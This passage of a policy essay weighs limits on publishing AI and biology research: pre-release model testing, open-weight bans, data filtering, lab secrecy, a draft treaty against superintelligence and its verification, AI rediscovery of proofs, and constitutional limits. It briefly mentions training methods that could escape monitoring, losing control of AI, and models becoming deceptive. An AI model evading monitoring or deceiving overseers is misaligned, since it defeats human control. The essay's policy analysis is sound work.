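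DeepSeek also judges its own models. Its committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, safety, law and product development and may invite outside experts. Liu notes that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Gregory Breit's wartime committee was voluntary too, but its physicists didn't earn money from the papers they reviewed.

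Amodei wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks it would have to be global. The American government's voluntary framework doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web. If only one country required testing, developers elsewhere could still publish weights worldwide, as the Paris laboratory published its fission results in 1939.

Testing before release fits the historical evidence better than the other main proposals. A review that takes weeks should reduce follow-on research very little, since publishing American patent applications about a year and a half earlier raised later citations by only about 15%. Testing also happens while the developer can still decide against release. It helps little if the tests can't detect the danger, and experts don't yet know how well a laboratory test predicts what thousands of determined users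 will do.

### Weights that are already public

A government that wants to restrict a published model faces a different problem from a developer deciding whether to publish. Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide in less than five hours, but Moonshot AI could not have done the same with Kimi K3 once its weights were public. Anyone may copy the 1.4 terabytes of files, which fit on a single hard drive. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only if they act at the right points.

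A ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American businesses would do little to stop attacks, because criminals and foreign governments would keep their copies. In the delay model, the ban would cause almost no delay, so even a small loss of benefits would outweigh what it achieved. The encryption controls of the 1990s had a similar weakness.

Supporters of a ban might have other aims, such as punishing companies that distil American models or keeping untrusted software out of important systems. Penalties for distillation and rules for those systems would serve the same aims without cutting off everyone else. Amodei, whose company would gain from less Chinese competition, also says a ban would do nothing about misuse because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

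A ban on Chinese models would also hurt American researchers if it reached universities, because many of the best open-weight models, which they can study and modify, are Chinese. Even while at war with Germany, the United States made German science books cheaper for its own scientists. A Chinese model could have hidden flaws that a chemistry handbook could not, so a laboratory has good reason to run one on an isolated computer. But the laboratory can take that precaution itself without a ban.

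## Limits on publishing dual-use and capability-relevant research

A laboratory can secure a model's weights, but its researchers will remember their findings, and outsiders may make the same discoveries. Some findings in biology are dangerous in themselves, and a reviewer can sometimes identify the passages that should not be published. People who want to restrict capability-relevant AI papers worry about where the whole field is heading, since each paper is usually harmless on its own, so they have to restrict much more.

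### Hazardous findings in biology

The United States controls high-risk biology research mainly through funding, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. A 2024 federal policy asked scientists and their institutions to identify risky experiments on dangerous pathogens before starting them and to plan how to reduce the risks. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

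Reviewing an experiment before it starts avoids the main problem in the H5N1 dispute, where the request for secrecy came after Fouchier had presented his results. But funding rules have little effect on private or foreign laboratories. They can also stop too much research if scientists can't tell what the rules cover. American companies responded to the vague 2007 export rule by avoiding any sale that might break it, and a university that could lose five years of grants has a similar reason to drop harmless work.

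The debate now covers data as well as papers, because AI models can learn from measurements that no human reader could absorb. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 article in *Science*, proposes graded controls that would keep most biological data open and require vetting only for access to the most hazardous. The evidence from Celera suggests that restricting data can reduce later research by 20% to 30%, but Celera restricted whole genes regardless of danger. A rule for a small set of hazardous measurements should affect far fewer researchers, although some of them might be designing vaccines.

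Developers can also leave hazardous material out of a model's training data without restricting what people can read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. These models did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also withstood attempts to teach them the missing material for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

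Anthropic reported a smaller effect in August 2025. Filtering cut its test model's margin over random guessing on questions about weapons of mass destruction by about a third, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks. Tests of ordinary tasks show little about what a vaccine researcher would lose, since that researcher may need the knowledge the developer removed.

### What AI laboratories already withhold

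AI companies have been publishing less for years without any government order. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training methods, citing competition and safety. Anthropic said the same year that it generally did not publish research on capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months.

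Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their leading models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions and added companies between those years, so the drop doesn't precisely measure how much companies' disclosure changed. The index also covers much more than research methods, including how people use a model after its release.

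A company can keep a method secret but still reveal that it works by releasing a product that uses it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but it did not explain how it had trained the model and hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, and published its method. OpenAI's competitors could infer that the approach was worth pursuing, much as Flerov drew conclusions from the missing physics papers, and they also had a working product to test. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the method entirely on its own.

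A laboratory that suddenly stops publishing reveals the most when it stops on only one topic. If it normally publishes everything but withholds one paper, rivals will wonder why. A company that publishes almost nothing reveals less, but it also withholds far more harmless research. A secret review board could face the same trade-off, since researchers would learn from each refusal that they had found something important.

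Company secrecy probably hinders outsiders much as the First World War hindered scientists, by keeping them from the most important recent work. The loss is hard to measure because companies themselves chose when to stop publishing and what to hide, and they may have hidden the methods that others were closest to finding. Researchers who change employers also take ideas with them, which scientists in enemy countries could rarely do.

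### A draft agreement to restrict AI research

A company that withholds a method can still use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping the work altogether. It was written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the risks of very capable AI, and sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, an AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until they can do so safely, which could take decades.

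The draft would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so developers could no longer train a model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

The draft would also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models, training methods that could escape monitoring, and better AI chips. A new international body would decide which restricted research to allow under supervision and which to prohibit. Countries would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

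Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary here because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the limits on computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² after about 4.2 years and would no longer need approval. Their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. With the better algorithms, a cluster of that size, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could train the model in a week instead of two years.

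Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

The transformer also shows how hard it would be to separate general research from applications. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 to improve machine translation, and under the draft, officials might well have classed the work as a permitted application. The new international body could change its definitions later, but the paper would already have been public. Applications also depend on general advances. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, uses the transformer's central mechanism, so a ban on general research in 2016 might have held back biology too.

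Scher and colleagues hope that the ban would do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that it might have to be fairly broad within the field. That hope looks optimistic given the historical evidence, because the ban would cover the most influential papers, and losing such papers did the most harm to scientists during the First World War. Supporters can reply that this comparison leaves out the reason for the ban. They think human extinction is likely enough to justify even a large loss of research, and studies of past restrictions cannot settle whether they are right.

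### Checking that restricted research has stopped

Each country would want proof that the others were obeying the restrictions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 measures that could help provide it. One is prepublication review, which would require AI companies and other high-risk organisations to submit their results to inspectors before publishing them. Software could do much of the checking.

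Scher ranks prepublication review eighth among 12 measures for known organisations, behind automated checks of computer code and inspectors stationed inside companies. The low ranking makes sense because review could slow the spread of findings but would reveal little about private research. Researchers submit only the papers they want to publish, and a company that keeps its methods secret submits none. Requiring researchers to register their plans in advance would catch some private research earlier, though nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead.

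The wartime committee that reviewed fission papers worked partly because a few journal editors controlled what physicists could publish. AI researchers post papers and code online themselves, so a review system would have to persuade or compel thousands of authors. Many of them would probably distrust the reviewers, as cryptographers distrusted the NSA.

Finding secret research would be harder still. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

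However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Inspectors could examine training runs on declared clusters for methods that nobody had used before the ban. A secret research group might still make discoveries, but it could not use them on those clusters without revealing itself. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because a group with its own large cluster could avoid this check.

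Informers might be the best defence against covert projects, because one that employs 1,000 people is hard to hide. The United States already pays people who report financial fraud between 10% and 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a government running a covert project could tell most employees only a fragment of the plan, as the Manhattan Project did.

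Criminal penalties would keep many people out of the field. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold fall in computing requirements would take 42 to 420 years instead of 4.2. Both the guess and the assumption of proportional progress are very uncertain. Progress could slow less than effort if the people who carried on were among the most skilled, or if AI systems did much of their work.

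The treaty's supporters regard mass exit from the field as a success, but it would be damaging in a system meant only to catch a few dangerous papers. Small firms seem to have been the most likely to abandon a field after wartime secrecy orders, and many did not return when the orders ended. Scher also warns that governments could misuse monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even without deliberate abuse, interviews and workplace surveillance could drive away people inspectors had no reason to suspect, as the American investigations of links with China apparently did.

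### Rediscovery by AI

Past secrets usually lasted until another skilled person made the same discovery or someone leaked them. AI models can now do some of the work of discovery. In July 2026, Hall reported in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that an MIT doctoral student and two University of California cryptographers had both used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways, to obtain proofs for the same problem. If one user can make a discovery with a model, another user of the same model may be able to make it too, so keeping the first user quiet achieves less.

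Different companies' models have also reached the same results. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain computing problems take exponentially long to solve.

In a more striking case, on 23 November 2026, both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The result means that no reasonably short series of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) puts the gap between the releases at 3 hours 47 minutes.

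The evidence does not establish that this was independent rediscovery within a day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought that the techniques looked similar and did not say whether the companies had worked independently. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs shared some ideas but differed in some key steps. miho, in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a news item submitted by a reader, calls the proofs independent but gives no evidence for this.

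OpenAI probably did not copy Anthropic's paper. Its proof came with about 440,000 lines of computer-checkable code, compared with Anthropic's 73,000, which would have been difficult to produce in under four hours. Its result was also weaker. Aaronson explains that Anthropic showed the calculation needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) steps for a table with n rows, while OpenAI showed only exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). If OpenAI had copied the proof, it would have had little reason to publish the weaker bound. But it could have heard earlier that a rival had succeeded, or both companies could have built on the same recent work.

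The release times are also a poor guide to how long the discovery would have stayed secret. If the two companies released such results independently and the gap averaged a month, the chance of a gap under four hours would be only about 0.5%, assuming the same kind of randomness as in the delay model. More likely, something connected the releases. For instance, OpenAI may have already had a proof and published it when Anthropic's appeared, in which case the discoveries could have been weeks apart.

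OpenAI published nine more mathematical papers the next day, as miho reports, which suggests that it sometimes releases finished work in batches.

Mathematics is also unusually suited to rediscovery by AI, because software can check a proof without a laboratory or a large experiment. Three computer scientists wrote in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas for their fast method of finding the cheapest way to connect a network, leaving them to verify and simplify it. A model can suggest an idea in biology or AI training just as easily, but someone still has to test it. AI therefore raises the rate of rediscovery (λ in the delay model) most in subjects where ideas are easy to test.

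If a laboratory withholds a discovery that its own model made, it should assume that rivals with equally good models could soon make it too. People limited to open-weight models might need several months longer. That could be enough time to fix a software flaw, but withholding the discovery would do little to delay the leading companies.

AI would also complicate the proposed research ban. Scher notes that copies of an AI researcher are harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections. He discusses stopping developers from training models that can do AI research, perhaps by limiting code to 5% of the training data. That would probably make the models worse at ordinary programming, so the ban would affect many people who are not involved in AI research.

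### A short hold compared with a broad ban

The delay model can show when it makes sense to withhold one finding and when to ban a whole area of research. In the invented example below, one finding is worth 1 unit a year to later research and the whole area is worth 100. The rediscovery rate is 1 a year during a six-month hold on the finding, but only 0.2 a year during a ten-year ban on the area, because far fewer people would be working on it.

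| | Six-month hold on one finding | Ten-year ban, danger only in that finding | Ten-year ban, danger throughout the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected delay for misusers | 0.39 years | 4.3 years | 4.3 years |
| Harm averted per year of delay | 3 | 3 | 300 |
| Total harm averted | 1.2 | 13 | 1,297 |
| Total benefit lost | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The hold is worthwhile, even though people who would misuse the finding will probably have it within a year or so. The ban prevents more than ten times as much harm from that finding as the hold does, but loses 2,000 times as much benefit. It makes sense only if research across the whole area is dangerous. In this example, the ban breaks even when each year of delay averts about 231 units of harm, or 2.3 times the yearly benefit of the research.

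A hazardous result in biology often resembles the finding in the first column, although some entire lines of biological research could be dangerous. Supporters of the draft treaty place general AI research in the last column. They fear the combined effect of many papers, without claiming that any particular one would cause a catastrophe. Withholding individual papers would therefore do almost nothing to address their concern.

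The historical evidence favours short holds. Secrecy orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect on the inventions that followed, although ordinary patent applications were also secret at the time. After the Second World War, citations to the suppressed inventions recovered within a few years. Longer interruptions did more lasting damage. Companies stayed out of fields for over a decade after wartime secrecy, and scientists cut off in the First World War had not caught up by 1930. The table leaves out losses that continue after a ban ends, so it probably understates the total loss from a ban.

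It also leaves out the main benefit Scher and colleagues expect, which is time to make advanced AI safe. If ten years of safety research prevented a catastrophe altogether, the ban would have done much more than delay it. A short hold can bring a similar but smaller benefit by giving defenders time to protect people before publication.

A hold on publication needs an end date that is hard to extend, because officials tend to choose the cautious option, as they did with wartime secrecy orders. The hold could end automatically unless reviewers gave a new reason to continue it.

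### Effects on safety research

Safety researchers often need the same knowledge that makes AI more capable. In 2017, researchers including members of OpenAI's safety team published a method for training AI systems from human judgements about which behaviour is better. They wanted to train systems to pursue goals that people find hard to specify. Companies later used the technique to make chatbots more helpful, and it became one of the foundations of ChatGPT. A reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have classed the paper as safety research, capability research or both.

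Withholding information can keep outside researchers from studying a danger. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so they could not examine it as they could the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. A safety team inside OpenAI still had access, so some research could continue, but only by people whose employer had a commercial interest in the results.

A treaty would affect safety research differently, because nobody would be allowed to train more advanced models. Researchers could still study existing ones, but critics can argue that methods tested on these may fail on more capable models. Scher and colleagues reply that they want to avoid testing on more capable models, since a failure at that stage might be irreversible. They also doubt that AI systems could quickly solve the safety problem, because the first systems able to do the work might not be trustworthy.

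None of the historical studies separates safety research from other follow-on work, so nobody can calculate how much safety research would lose under publication limits. Publishing a model's failures and the tests that found them, without explaining how to train the model, should do little harm. But outsiders who want to know whether a training method makes models deceptive need to know the method. Vetted access could help them if it extended to independent researchers who might embarrass the company, not only to those the company already trusts.

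### The constitutional argument over classifying AI research

An American law that classified private AI research would restrict what people may say about their own ideas. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but probably not model weights. People can read an algorithm and argue about it, whereas weights are billions of numbers that instruct a machine. The appeals panel in *Bernstein* similarly distinguished readable source code from the version that only a computer uses. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could restrict the release of weights more easily than the publication of a paper explaining how to train them.

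Courts presume that a government ban on publication is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a ban only if publication threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They think a ban on publishing AI research would struggle to pass that test, because the government has no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to the explosion of an atomic bomb.

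Supporters of classification can answer that waiting for such a demonstration would defeat its purpose. The born-secret rules for nuclear weapons remain in force, and in the *Progressive* case a judge temporarily stopped publication. Opponents can point out that no higher court ruled on that decision and that the judge was dealing with a known weapon. A paper on training algorithms would cause harm only if other people read it, built a better model and then misused or lost control of it. That harm might be irreparable, but it would be hard to call it direct or immediate.

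A licensing system for releasing models would have a better chance in court. Mark and Scher explain that courts can accept licensing if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government must justify any refusal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert training to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons fits this precedent better than the more speculative fear of losing control of AI.

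Critics reply that testing a language model means judging the text it produces, so a safety rule could turn into censorship. Mark and Scher accept that the line between a model's speech and its conduct is blurry. They think a rule that targets specific dangers could still survive a legal challenge, but that regulators should plan for courts to apply their strictest standard. An agency would also need clear authority from Congress.

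Signing the draft treaty would not remove these problems, because the Supreme Court decided in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. The government has more freedom to attach conditions to its own grants, as it does in biology, but leading AI companies rely mainly on private money. The government might also try to regulate large experiments as conduct while leaving people free to publish ideas. That would cover the treaty's limits on training runs but not its ban on publishing and teaching.

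Officials would find it easier to defend a hold on one hazardous finding than a ban on a research area, because they could specify the danger and an end date. They would still have to persuade a judge that the finding was dangerous. Mark and Scher note that the government often avoids prosecuting leaks because a trial could reveal more secrets. Rival laboratories could similarly learn from a public lawsuit which AI paper was worth finding.
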